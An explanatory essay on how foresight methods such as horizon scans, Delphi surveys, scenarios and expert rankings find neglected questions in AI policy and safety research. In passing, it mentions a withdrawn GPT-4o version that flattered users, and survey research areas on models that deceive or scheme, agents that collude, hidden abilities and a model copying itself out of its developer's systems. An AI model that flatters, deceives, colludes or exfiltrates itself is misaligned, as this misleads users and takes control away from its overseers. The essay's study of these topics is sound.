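# Blind spots in AI policy and research: how foresight exercises find neglected questions and what they miss

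## What a blind spot is and how foresight looks for one

Companion chatbots are AI programs that people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. In 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after forming a romantic attachment to one. In October 2025, California's governor signed a law that requires operators to have a plan for users who mention suicide (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*). By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on such products, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

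Foresight is structured work on several possible futures to make better decisions now, usually without attaching probabilities. Governments, international bodies and researchers apply it to AI partly in the hope of finding questions like this one before the harm occurs. Their methods range from expert surveys to role-play games and short stories. They look for blind spots, which are questions that matter to a decision but that the people responsible have not asked, or have asked but not followed up with work or rules. "Neglected question" is a looser term for any question that gets little work relative to its importance.

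### Three kinds of blind spot

The definition of a blind spot covers failures that have little in common. A question is *unimagined* if nobody in the group has thought of it. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, publishes an expert panel's assessment of the field every five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports the latest panel's conclusion that AI is already transforming mathematics, software development and the creative industries, which people had believed to be beyond its reach. The panel also concluded that few had predicted the present state of AI even five years earlier. A ministry that assumes machines cannot do mathematics has no reason to ask how it should train mathematicians once they can. "Few" implies that some people did predict it, and a question that is unimagined inside a ministry may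 be ordinary conversation in a nearby laboratory. The label therefore only makes sense for a particular group at a particular time.

A *sidelined* question is one that some people know about but that never reaches the agenda. In May 2025 OpenAI explained why it had released, and then withdrawn, a sycophantic version of its GPT-4o model, one that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Staff had discussed the risk for a while, and some expert testers had remarked that the model felt slightly off, but none of the company's pre-launch tests checked for sycophancy. The company also had researchers studying users' emotional reliance on chatbots, the subject of the companion laws, but their work was not yet part of the process for deciding on a release.

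An *unresourced* question is on the agenda but has no staff, money or rule behind it. Internal deployment, a company's use of its own AI systems inside the company, became an unresourced question within months. In April 2025 it was still mostly sidelined. A few experts had pointed to it as a possible legal loophole, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) set out to start an informed discussion of how to govern it. By the end of that year, California and New York had both enacted laws that explicitly mention internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found that neither law defines key trigger terms such as "extensively" or creates a way to verify independently what a company reports. The authorities receive confidential summaries of risk without the evaluation data behind them, so they still have to rely on what the companies tell them.

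It can be hard to tell from outside which failure has occurred. The first draft of the European Union's AI Act had no rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. A reader can't tell from the text alone whether the drafters overlooked these models or left them for later. The distinction matters because each failure has a different remedy. An unimagined question needs ideas from outside the group, a sidelined one needs somebody to take it to the people who set priorities, and an unresourced one needs a budget line or a clause in a statute rather than more imagination.

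### Foresight and forecasting

Forecasting means stating how likely a defined event is, so that someone can score the statement later. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on that question, and one who gave it 20% scores 0.64. Events that nobody wrote a question about don't affect the score, so a forecaster can have an excellent score and still miss the most important event of the year.

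Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts about AI with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, and for the most part only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. A planner can use this comparison to correct the next forecast, but it doesn't help with finding questions that were missing from the forecasters' list.

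Foresight starts from that missing question. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) write in *Steering AI's Future*, a paper for the OECD, that foresight aims to widen the range of developments people consider and does not try to "get the future right". *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a guide from the British government's science office, GO-Science, contrasts foresight with forecasting models. Forecasters can vary a model's assumptions, such as the rate of economic growth, to produce high, medium and low outcomes. But the model keeps one fixed picture of how the whole system works, which becomes less reliable the further ahead one looks, whereas foresight allows for changes in the system itself.

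Some forecasters see little point in the distinction. They argue that a good forecast already covers a range of outcomes, and that a range with probabilities must be more useful than one without, since planners have to decide what to prepare for first. This argument has considerable merit. Foresight exercises also consider likelihood when they rank their findings. GO-Science, for example, advises teams to place each finding on a chart of likelihood against impact. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (2026) observes that organisations increasingly blend the two approaches, although its own search for early signs of change assigned no probabilities.

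The objection fails on one point because a distribution covers only the outcomes that somebody has defined. It is also weak where the probabilities would be guesses. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) give three reasons why this is true of many AI risks: the historical record is thin, the models change quickly, and their behaviour in controlled tests does not always predict their behaviour after release. They argue that governments have to decide anyway, because conclusive data may come too late to prevent the harm.

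### Five methods

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs of a change that may become important. The results are then filtered and ranked. GO-Science suggests starting with no more than ten people, who look beyond their organisation's usual sources, for example at foreign newspapers or researchers' social media posts. Each person writes a page a week on something that might matter, so ten people produce sixty pages in six weeks, which are then sorted in a workshop. Somebody has usually published the signal already, so scanning works best for questions that have been raised but sidelined, and it misses what its sources leave out. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which uses machine learning to find AI incidents and hazards in world news, relied only on media reports in early 2025, and Perset and colleagues conceded that its information was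 most likely incomplete.

A Delphi is a survey in which experts answer in rounds, see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. GO-Science recommends 12 to 16 panellists. Each first offers about ten issues, which gives the organisers 120 to 160 before they merge similar ones. The panellists then choose their top ten from the merged list. In the last round they score the most popular issues, perhaps 40% of the total, for importance and sometimes for the urgency of a policy response. Anonymity protects panellists who raise issues their colleagues would dismiss, so the method suits sidelined questions. The urgency scores may also bring out some unresourced ones. But an issue that only one expert understands may get only one vote and be dropped before the scoring. GO-Science warns organisers not to confine themselves to the highest-scoring issues, but the rarest ideas have already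 been dropped by then.

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, used to test plans. Scenario builders often choose two critical uncertainties, which are important to the outcome and hard to predict, and combine two possible outcomes of each to get four futures. For AI, the two might be whether anyone can download the strongest models and whether governments agree on common rules. Officials can then run a stress test, asking how a policy would perform in each future. A licensing scheme designed for five large companies would perform very differently if thousands of people ran a strong model at home. Scenarios are good at exposing unresourced questions of this type, where a policy exists on paper but lacks the powers or people it needs. Their weak point is the choice of uncertainties, because whatever the builders did not think to vary tends to stay the same in all four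 futures.

In a role-play game, people play governments, companies or other actors and respond to events that a facilitator sets. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, made the case for such games in a 1987 essay that the blog Conversable Economist (2020) quotes at length. Games hold people's attention and let officials mock their own government's policies without much risk, but Schelling granted that, despite these merits, ordinary analysis could in principle reach the same results. He argued that games differ because nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them, while an opponent can reveal one by making an unexpected move. Designers therefore use games to find questions they haven't imagined, but the move still has to occur to somebody at the table, and players with the same training will probably surprise each other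 less.

Fiction writers put a character into a possible future and have to settle details that a policy paper can leave open, such as whom a patient calls when an automated clinic turns her away. If the writer can't find an answer, there may be no rule. The method is meant to find small, practical questions like this that are unimagined, but it can also find unresourced ones, such as when a complaints office exists but has no staff. Some projects use stories for another purpose. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) describes work on governing the high seas in which researchers used machine learning to sort thousands of scientific papers into themes, built scenarios from the themes, and finally turned the scenarios into short science fiction. The papers had largely fixed the subjects by then, so the stories probably did more to convey questions than to find them.

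### How to tell whether a search worked

Perset and colleagues report that an OECD expert group listed 38 potential future risks of AI after a literature review, expert discussions and a public consultation. Whether 38 is a good result depends on what share of the important risks the group found. People can debate how many of the 38 are important, but nobody knows how many important risks exist, for Schelling's reason: a group that could write out the complete list would not need the exercise. Only partial tests of the group's coverage are therefore possible.

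A retrospective check compares what an exercise listed with what later happened. AI100 has one built in, since each panel answers the same 12 standing questions and compares recent developments with the previous panel's assessments. The fixed questions make the comparison fair, but successive panels could all miss a subject that falls outside them. Loose wording also makes a check less useful. One of the OECD group's priorities is "minor to serious AI incidents and disasters" in critical systems, which almost any bad news would confirm. The check should also cover the long list, not just the priorities. None of the ten risks that Perset and colleagues print as priorities mentions emotional dependence on chatbots. If the subject was among the other 28, the group thought of it and ranked it low. Otherwise, it is more likely that nobody raised it.

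Comparing two independent lists takes less time. If two groups work separately on the same subject and their lists are nearly identical, there may be few questions left to find. If the lists barely overlap, a third group would probably find many more. Statisticians can also use the overlap to estimate roughly how many questions both groups missed. These inferences depend on the groups being independent, because groups that read the same journals and recruit from the same universities will agree partly because they overlook the same things. GO-Science's advice to draw on other people's published scans is sensible for a busy team, but it makes the comparison less reliable.

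One can also check whether anyone acted on the finding, which matters most for sidelined and unresourced questions. GO-Science cites a case from outside AI in which Britain's Food Standards Agency invited 300 people to take part in a Delphi on the next ten years of the food system, then used the results to focus its research programme for two years. That may be unusual. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) summarises earlier studies of technology foresight. One found that exercises in several European countries had influenced research priorities but had limited effect on regulation. Another noted that few exercises connect their findings to any instrument for carrying them out. This evidence is second-hand and concerns technology in general.

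GO-Science admits that even when action follows a foresight exercise, it is hard to prove that the exercise caused it, so it urges teams to involve decision-makers from the start. Policy action often has other causes. Legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills in American states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). California passed its companion chatbot law a year earlier, and the sponsor's account of how it passed begins with Sewell Setzer's death and his mother's testimony at the hearings.

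## Horizon scans: one on AI and data, and one checked after ten years

In his 2006 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush announced a programme to promote biofuels, and the European Union followed with similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed how these fuels might harm the environment, and the damage became apparent only much later. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) write in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that their field might have foreseen this issue if anyone had been looking. William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at Cambridge, responded by organising a horizon scan, and he and his colleagues have run one every year since 2009.

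Their scans cover biodiversity and only occasionally mention AI. But the organisers publish how many issues remain after each step, and they have since checked their first list against what happened. The scan of AI and data described below has no such record yet.

### Where an issue can be lost

The organisers first set the scope by deciding what they want to know, how far ahead to look and who will use the answer. Issues outside that scope are excluded before anyone assesses them. *Scanning horizons in research, policy and practice*, by Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, describes how US Forest Service staff tried a preliminary search on "natural resources and the environment", found it too broad and narrowed the subject to forests. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues excluded six submissions about the political upheaval in research and aid funding from *A horizon scan of biological conservation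 issues for 2026*, published in January 2026, because these changes were already happening and widely discussed.

Each of the 26 participants then submitted two to five issues, drawn from their own research and from asking other people, for a total of 96. They consulted an estimated 700 people. The organisers say only that just over 10% of these contacts were outside Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan, which is a small share for a scan of the whole world's wildlife. The later steps can remove or reword an issue but aren't designed to add one, so the scan misses any question that none of these people raised, however careful the scoring is.

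The organisers then merged two pairs of similar submissions, which left 88. Merging can also lose ideas. If one person submits "chatbots that give bad medical advice" and another submits "people who grow attached to chatbots", an organiser might combine them under "chatbot harms", and the second idea would probably be overlooked.

In the first round of scoring, each participant privately scored every issue from 1 to 1000 for its novelty and potential impact over the next five to ten years. The organisers circulated the list in three orders so that scorers' fatigue would not always affect the same issues. They then turned the scores into ranks. Sutherland and Ockendon explain that the scans use medians rather than means to reduce bias. A median stops one enthusiast from pushing an issue up the list, but it can also hide the views of a well-informed minority. If 8 of 26 people rank an issue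 first and the other 18 rank it thirtieth, its median rank is 30.

A separate rule removes issues that are too familiar. In the 2026 scan, an issue was too familiar if more than 55% of participants had heard of it, and three issues crossed that threshold. Participants could argue for bringing back a familiar or low-ranked issue if they thought it significant enough, and they brought back one. Wintle and colleagues defend this kind of rule because, in their experience, people asked for novel issues drift towards important ones that everybody knows. But the rule can exclude policy blind spots, because specialists often know the sidelined and unresourced questions in their field very well. For example, a panel of AI lawyers in early 2025 might have removed internal deployment as too familiar.

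Thirty-five issues reached a workshop in September 2025. Beforehand, each participant looked into four or five issues that other people had submitted. According to Wintle and colleagues, organisers usually assign each issue to non-experts, hoping they will have fewer preconceptions, and rely on the experts to speak up anyway. Nobody is told who submitted what. During the discussion, the eight people in the example above can try to persuade the other 18. Everyone then scored the issues again, and the top 15 went into the published list.

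This last step removed twenty issues, but the first round had already removed about fifty, before the group had discussed anything. Organisers worried about losing good ideas should probably look at that first round first. Keeping a record of rejected ideas also helps. The organisers of a scan of Antarctic science cut roughly 1,000 questions to 80 and put the full set in a public database, so anyone can check later whether they rejected an important one.

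### Nineteen experts on AI and data

Adam Zable and Stefaan Verhulst of the Governance Lab at New York University ran a looser scan, without scoring, and reported it in June 2026 in *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI*. They held two workshops for a total of 19 people. Participants included the chief statisticians of the World Bank and the OECD, Taiwan's first digital minister, the head of open data policy in Brazil's federal audit office, and staff from Microsoft and from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The organisers selected for seniority and for a spread of institutions and regions, including the Global South.

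Each workshop had three phases. Participants first named developments in data access, governance and reuse that they thought were emerging or under-recognised. The organisers gave them no framework at this stage, to avoid steering them. The group then discussed what was driving each development and whether it would last. Finally, participants tested each one against their own work, looking for counter-examples as well as support.

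Afterwards Zable and Verhulst went through the notes and kept the developments that had come up in both workshops and from several types of institution. They merged those that overlapped and set aside those that reflected only one institution's circumstances, which left seven signals.

The issue that looks most like a blind spot concerns inference. Rules on data mostly cover who may hold, use or publish a dataset. In Taiwan, a navigation app showed drivers accurate countdowns for red lights, although the government kept the official timing data on protected networks and had never released it. The company had inferred the timings from GPS traces and the pattern of vehicles stopping. Because it had never obtained the dataset, rules about access to the dataset did not settle who may audit or challenge knowledge produced in this way, or what people can do if it harms them.

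Another signal is that machines are becoming the main users and producers of data. People increasingly ask chatbots about their rights or public services, and if a chatbot draws on an outdated page, the agency responsible has little ability to see or correct the mistake. A third is that open-data policy assumed publishers could see who was reusing their data and for what, but they often can't once the data has been used to train an AI model. The remaining four are the rising cost of maintaining public data under heavy automated traffic, the fragmentation of rules between agencies and countries, governments' growing wish to keep data under national control, and weak incentives to share data. Participants added that in many places open-data policies remain formally in force but the political will behind them has gone, which leaves open data without resources.

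Zable and Verhulst reason that when experts in different positions report the same development, it is more likely to be systemic. This is a sensible way to confirm a trend, but it risks missing weak signals, since the first sign of a change may be visible from only one institution. The traffic-light case came from a single place, and the organisers probably kept it because other participants recognised the mechanism. The paper lists the participants but not the items the organisers set aside, so nobody can repeat the Antarctic check on it.

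Zable and Verhulst acknowledge that their nineteen participants brought the views of their own institutions, so the results may give too little weight to regions and subjects with few representatives. They add that participants may have deferred to high-status colleagues or settled on worries that were already prominent. The participant list supports the first concern. Several participants work on open data or open licensing, and strain on open data is the first signal. None of the affiliations is a privacy regulator, a trade union or a hospital. Some of the signals also seem to have been prominent already, since it is hard to believe that national control of data or AI companies' scraping of websites would have passed the conservation scan's 55% test in 2026. Zable and Verhulst describe the signals as changes "already underway". Their scan seems better suited to showing officials which known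 problems belong together than to finding problems nobody has thought of.

### Fifteen topics, ten years later

It is too early to say whether those seven signals were well chosen, but there is a partial answer for the first conservation scan. In *Ten Years On*, published in 2019, Sutherland and colleagues returned to the 15 topics they had identified in 2009. They wrote a short review of each topic, counted the scientific and news articles that mentioned it before and after the scan, and used a Delphi-style process to score how much its importance had changed.

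Five topics had become prominent and had widespread effects, among them microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones and similar devices to collect environmental data. Six had developed moderately, one had had little effect and three had not emerged. So 11 of the 15 topics had grown at least moderately in importance, which is somewhat fewer than the "almost all" in Sutherland and Ockendon's summary.

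The topics were also unfamiliar at the time, which makes the result more impressive. The researchers surveyed 12 conservation organisations about the list in 2010 and again in 2018. Wintle and colleagues report that in the first survey, 77% of respondents had not heard of microplastics as an issue and 54% had not heard of synthetic meat. According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, the conservation scans identified both topics about six years before they drew public attention. Sutherland and Ockendon give the exercise's annual budget as £9,000, which looks like good value for a list with five big successes in 15.

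The ten-year review could not detect topics that the scan had missed. In information retrieval terms, it estimates *precision*, the share of flagged items that turn out to matter, at 11 out of 15 on a generous count and 5 out of 15 on a strict one. It can't estimate *recall*, the share of important items that were flagged, because it began with the 15 topics on the list. Its result would have been the same if the list had omitted the most important conservation problem of the 2010s. Wintle and colleagues, Sutherland among them, acknowledge that research on missed issues is still needed.

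The review is also weak evidence that the scoring worked, because it did not track the issues that the panel rejected in 2009. If those issues grew just as often, the scoring added nothing. The reviewers were checking their own scan, and Sutherland and colleagues concede in the 2026 paper that nobody can tell whether listing an issue affected what happened to it.

All of this is evidence about horizon scanning as a method, not about AI. A six-year lead may be hard to repeat in AI, since few people predicted five years ago where the field would be now. Sutherland and Ockendon also admit that they have struggled to recruit people with a good grasp of new technologies, which would harm a scan of AI more. The conservation scans did include one AI topic, artificial superintelligence, on the 2016 list, and Sutherland and colleagues' latest review counts it as an issue that has developed rapidly.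 But the developments they cite are mostly uses of AI such as identifying species, processing images and sound, and drawing maps. These show that AI became important to conservation, which is a much looser prediction than superintelligence.

Listing a question as a priority doesn't ensure that it gets much research. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* found that, ten years after the questions were listed, some that people rated highly relevant had received few review papers, including questions about freshwater ecosystems and the effects of conservation projects.

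### Artificial canaries

Some known questions wait because nobody can say when they will become urgent. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to find early warning signs, named after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. Starting from a large possible impact of AI, experts first list milestones on the way to it. They then draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first allows progress on the second. Finally, they choose as canaries the milestones that have many outgoing arrows or that lie on the only route to something important. Governments can then monitor research on these milestones.

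Cremer and Whittlestone's first illustration is the manipulation of voters. Researchers would interview people who run online political campaigns and ask what holds them back. One plausible answer is that targets stop chatting when they realise they are talking to a bot. Specialists in language technology and in how children acquire language would then map the abilities a more convincing bot needs. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest sentiment analysis, the automatic detection of opinion and emotion in text, as a possible canary, or early warning sign. The questions are well designed because they draw on what the experts know. A machine-learning researcher has no special knowledge of the route to human-level AI but knows where today's methods fail, so the interviewer asks about those failures and turns them into milestones.

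The second illustration concerns AI that performs at the level of an average adult on the mental abilities that economically useful work requires. It draws on real interviews, in which 25 experts described the limits of existing methods. From these, the two researchers identified three candidate canaries: representing things as separate, reusable concepts; flexible memory; and reasoning about things not visible in a scene, such as number or intention. But they drew the graph without the group of experts that the method calls for, and they describe it as far from definitive.

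The approach works only if the warning comes some time before the impact. If a single advance reaches several milestones at once, the canary and the impact may arrive together, and Cremer and Whittlestone accept that progress after a canary could be very fast. They also worry that a good map of milestones could help developers reach them sooner. Somebody has to choose the impact before the mapping begins, so the method can move a known question up the agenda at the right moment, but a scan or some other source has to supply the question.

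### Can AI tools widen the search?

Many people who run scans now use AI for part of the work. The World Economic Forum and OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) reports a survey of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. Two-thirds already used AI, and 60% of those users applied it to horizon scanning. When they described the benefits, 39% mentioned saving time, 12% new ideas and only 7% better quality or broader scope. The most common reservation, at 30%, was that the output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Another 10% complained of bias, including reliance on English-language, Western and historical data. The respondents came from the networks of three organisations that promote foresight and were describing their own impressions, so the survey can't show whether AI improved their searches.

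The case for a wider search is strongest at the collection step, because software can scan far more material than 26 people and their contacts can. Wintle and colleagues describe a system that has informed the Australian government's biosecurity decisions since 2006. It gathers news, research and social media posts using keywords as broad as "outbreak" and "dead", and a community of registered users sorts the results. It picked up a report of oyster herpes at a British farm that had bought used equipment from a diseased farm in France. Further work showed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad, and Australia began to decontaminate all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. The search still depended on people's choice of keywords, although nobody had to think of used oyster equipment in advance.

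Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval*, tested a document-ranking tool on past health scans. An analyst marks a few documents as relevant, and the program moves the most similar ones to the top of the list. In theory this saved around 65% of the reading while finding 95% of the relevant documents. But an analyst can't tell during a scan when they have reached 95%, and with a statistical rule for deciding when to stop, the saving fell to about 20%. On news about quantum technologies, the basic version saved almost no reading, since an analyst who read half the ranked list would have found 53% of the relevant articles, hardly better than reading in random order.

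Schmidt and colleagues measured recall in this test only against documents that the search had already retrieved and one analyst had judged relevant, so relevant documents that the search never retrieved do not count as misses. Because the program sorts by similarity, the 5% left unread will tend to be the documents least like those already found, which may be the ones people need when they are scanning for something new.

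The worry about familiar answers applies more directly to chatbots. For *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot for types of weak signal that could warn of disease outbreaks. Its answers included fever cases in emergency departments, social media trends, mosquito activity and dying birds, none of which would surprise an epidemiologist. When they asked for signs that a disease would spread beyond the first outbreak, they got nearly the same list. They ran this test in April 2024, and chatbots have improved so much since then that it is weak evidence of what a current model would produce.

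The worry also matters less for some blind spots than for others. A chatbot that repeats what many people have already written may be enough to help an official find a question that only the ministry has missed. It is less likely to help with a question that hardly anyone has written about. The survey respondents' complaint about Western and English-language data suggests that it may also miss questions that are well known elsewhere.

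The 2026 conservation scan nearly tested this by accident. Before the workshop, the organisers realised that two submissions were AI-written. They gave both extra scrutiny, and neither reached the final 15. This is very weak evidence, because only about one submission in six made the list. Two submissions of ordinary quality would both have failed about 70% of the time, even without the extra scrutiny. A fair test would mix a few dozen AI-written issues into the anonymous list, without telling the scorers, and compare the shares of AI-written and human-written issues that were selected.

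## A survey of 53 experts on which safety research to fund

Participants in a horizon scan supply the issues. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, instead wrote a list of research areas and asked experts to rate them. Several overviews of AI safety and security research already existed, but none ranked the options. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) worried that without a ranking, money and attention would go to the most visible laboratories and crowd out less publicised work that might achieve more.

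They based the list mainly on a 2024 review of open problems in the safety of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and revised it after talking to about 15 experts. The final version had 105 areas in 20 categories. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 answered between December 2024 and March 2025. Each person chose one or more categories that matched their expertise and rated only the areas in those categories. This kept the task short, but each area received an average of only 5.2 assessments.

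### How the score works

Respondents rated two statements about each area, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". *Importance* was agreement that solving the area's core problems, and putting the solutions into practice, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. *Tractability* was agreement that about $10 million of additional, targeted spending over the next two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two averages:

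promise = mean importance × mean tractability

The researchers multiplied the ratings for importance and tractability, for a maximum score of 25, because they thought an area should do well on both to count as a priority. An area that averages 4 on each scores 16, while one with 5 for importance and 3 for tractability scores 15. They set the harm thresholds to give people from different fields something concrete to judge, and compared these thresholds to the numerical safety goals that nuclear regulators use. They set the funding amount at $10 million over two years because funders can realistically make decisions on that scale.

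An agreement scale records how sure people are that a research area meets a threshold, but not how far the area exceeds it. Someone who is certain that one line of research would prevent a thousand deaths and another a million should answer 5 for both.

These were the ten highest scores, with the number of raters in brackets:

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
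| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether a model deceives, schemes, persuades or understands its own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Tools for monitoring what LLM agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
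| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Detecting unmeasured or hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 7 | Measuring and testing groups of AI agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of systems with many agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 9 | Quantifying cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |

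Most of these promising areas involve finding out what AI systems can do or watching what they are doing. Theories of why deep learning works ranked last. The list may be of limited help with abilities that nobody has imagined. One respondent commented that researchers may detect an ability they already suspect, but an unexpected one could be much harder to find.

All six areas of research on how AI agents behave together ranked highly, at 7, 8, 11, 16, 17 and 18. They include whether agents might collude and whether a few malicious ones could destabilise a larger group. O'Brien and colleagues see these rankings as a sign of growing concern. However, no more than seven people rated any of the six areas, and they had all chosen the category as one they knew about. Other categories had different raters, so differences in scores may partly reflect who did the rating. The raters in this category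 may well be right, but their scores don't show that other researchers share their concern.

The same problem affects another headline result. Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area a 4 or higher on both scales, which O'Brien and colleagues treat as a strong signal for funders. But we would expect specialists to say that something in their own field deserves $10 million. The survey was anonymous, so its organisers couldn't check whether people favoured the areas they worked on.

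### Important, but not for $10 million

Some areas scored high on importance and much lower on tractability. The gap was largest for access control and interface hardening, which means limiting who and what can reach a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This area averaged 4.75 for importance, among the highest in the survey, but 2.75 for tractability, so it ranked 44th of the 76 scored areas.

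Other areas with large gaps were the security of hardware and software suppliers (4.57 and 3.00), the protection of model weights and encryption keys (4.50 and 3.25), and confidential computing, which keeps data and models protected while a chip processes them (4.57 and 3.43). Preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's systems scored 4.00 and 2.75. Two areas on the list involve studying models from the inside to understand how LLMs reason and to discover what a model knows but does not reveal.

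These may be good candidates for unresourced questions, since the raters agreed that the work matters but doubted that a modest grant would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues list them in a separate table and recommend larger, coordinated programmes over two to five years. A funder who read only the main ranking would probably miss most of them.

A later project supports the general pattern. *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) presents an agenda that the AI security company Irregular wrote with RAND, an American research institute, after consulting more than 20 experts. It lists the top ten priorities by importance and, separately, the top ten by cost-effectiveness. Shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response ranked as the most cost-effective. Many of the most important priorities, including methods for getting confidential computing widely adopted, were also among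 the hardest. Separate lists seem better for this purpose, because nobody has to decide how many points of tractability are worth a point of importance.

### One rating away from fifth place

Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. Four people rated its tractability, so at least one person rated tractability but not importance. If that person had given importance a 3, for "neutral", its average importance rating would have been (5 + 5 + 5 + 3) ÷ 4 = 4.50, and its score 4.50 × 4.25 = 19.13, level with tests of hacking ability in fifth place. A 2 would have lowered the score to 18.06, level with ninth place, and a 1 to 17.00, level with fifteenth.

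O'Brien and colleagues scored only areas with at least three ratings on each question, so the area would not have been ranked if one of the three experts had skipped the importance question. The second-ranked area was also one rating away from being left out.

A single rating changes an area's score less when more people have rated that area. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden abilities, which ranked sixth. One more importance rating of 3 would have lowered its score from 18.59 to 18.25, about a sixth of the drop in the first example. That small drop would still have moved it to eighth, because only 0.59 points separate sixth place from tenth.

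Averages can also hide sharp disagreement. Building AI systems whose safety people can formally verify came 45th, with an average importance of 3.92 from 12 raters. The published mean and variance imply that seven or eight of them considered it vital and gave it a 5, while three or four considered it nearly worthless and gave it a 1 or a 2. The reasons for that split would be more useful than the rank to someone looking for neglected work, but the survey collected few of them.

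The list of the 15 "most promising" areas also contains a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues say they included only areas that averaged at least 4 on both scales, but two of the 15 score lower on tractability. These are the emergent behaviour of interacting agents (3.86) and the understanding of LLM reasoning (3.50). The list also omits two areas that meet the rule, transparency and communication between agents, and aligning AI with a plurality of values. The mistake is minor, but it would mislead a funder who used the 15 as a shortlist.

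O'Brien and colleagues admit that 53 responses was below their goal and ask readers to treat the results as directional, which seems right. The table is reasonable evidence that many of these specialists favour testing and monitoring, but very poor evidence that one area in the top ten deserves money before another. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* reports a newer, larger study, a Delphi in which 272 experts prioritised 24 kinds of risk. But they assessed harms, so a funder would still have to work out which research would reduce them.

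### How neglected work can drop out

The organisers left out governance, policy and sociotechnical research (the study of how technology and society affect each other). They wanted to compare technical measures in detail and suggested that later surveys could cover the rest. This was a sensible way to keep the questionnaire manageable, but it means a funder can't use the results to choose between a better test for dangerous abilities and a study of who should act when a model fails such a test.

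Open-ended questions can produce different results. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) asked 17 AI safety experts what research or other activity would most reduce existential risk. Governance research was among the three directions that excited them most, along with testing models from the outside and studying their inner workings. The interviews, which ended in February 2024, also had gaps, since nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a historically influential group, was available to take part.

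The harm threshold further limits what the survey covers. Emotional dependence on chatbots is not among the 105 areas. The closest entries concern persuasion and how interactive AI may change people's decisions. A respondent who knew about emotional dependence could have proposed it in a comment box, but might reasonably have doubted that it belonged in a survey about events that kill more than 100 people.

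Both the list and the invitations relied heavily on existing publications. The organisers first invited the lead author of each paper they had chosen as an example of an area, then looked for other specialists. If nobody has published on a question, there is no lead author to invite. Respondents still suggested 16 research directions that were missing from the list, which O'Brien and colleagues accept was incomplete. These suggestions may be the survey's most useful result for finding questions that its organisers had not imagined, but the paper gives only their number, in a footnote, and nobody rated them.

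Finally, 29 of the 105 areas received too few ratings to be scored:

| Category | Areas dropped |
|---|---|
| Learning, reasoning and scaling in LLMs (4 of 7) | How models learn from examples in a prompt; what influences that learning; theory of scaling; effects of scale and training on reasoning |
| Tests for specific domains (1 of 4) | Tests of automated AI research and development |
| Fairness (all 6) | Changing or limited data; representation and participation; detecting and reducing bias; languages, cultures and media; overlapping group identities; conflicting definitions of fairness |
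| Accountability (all 4) | Auditing; detecting and attributing AI output; automated regulatory compliance; limiting concentration of power |
| Ethics (all 5) | Ethics-aware training; ethical decision-making; reducing harmful output; cultural sensitivity; long-term ethical consistency |
| Privacy (all 5) | New privacy risks; inferring sensitive facts from harmless data; complex data; models of privacy; encrypting inputs and outputs |
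| Safety of systems other than LLMs (all 4) | Safe reinforcement learning; robots; vision and perception; whole-brain emulation |

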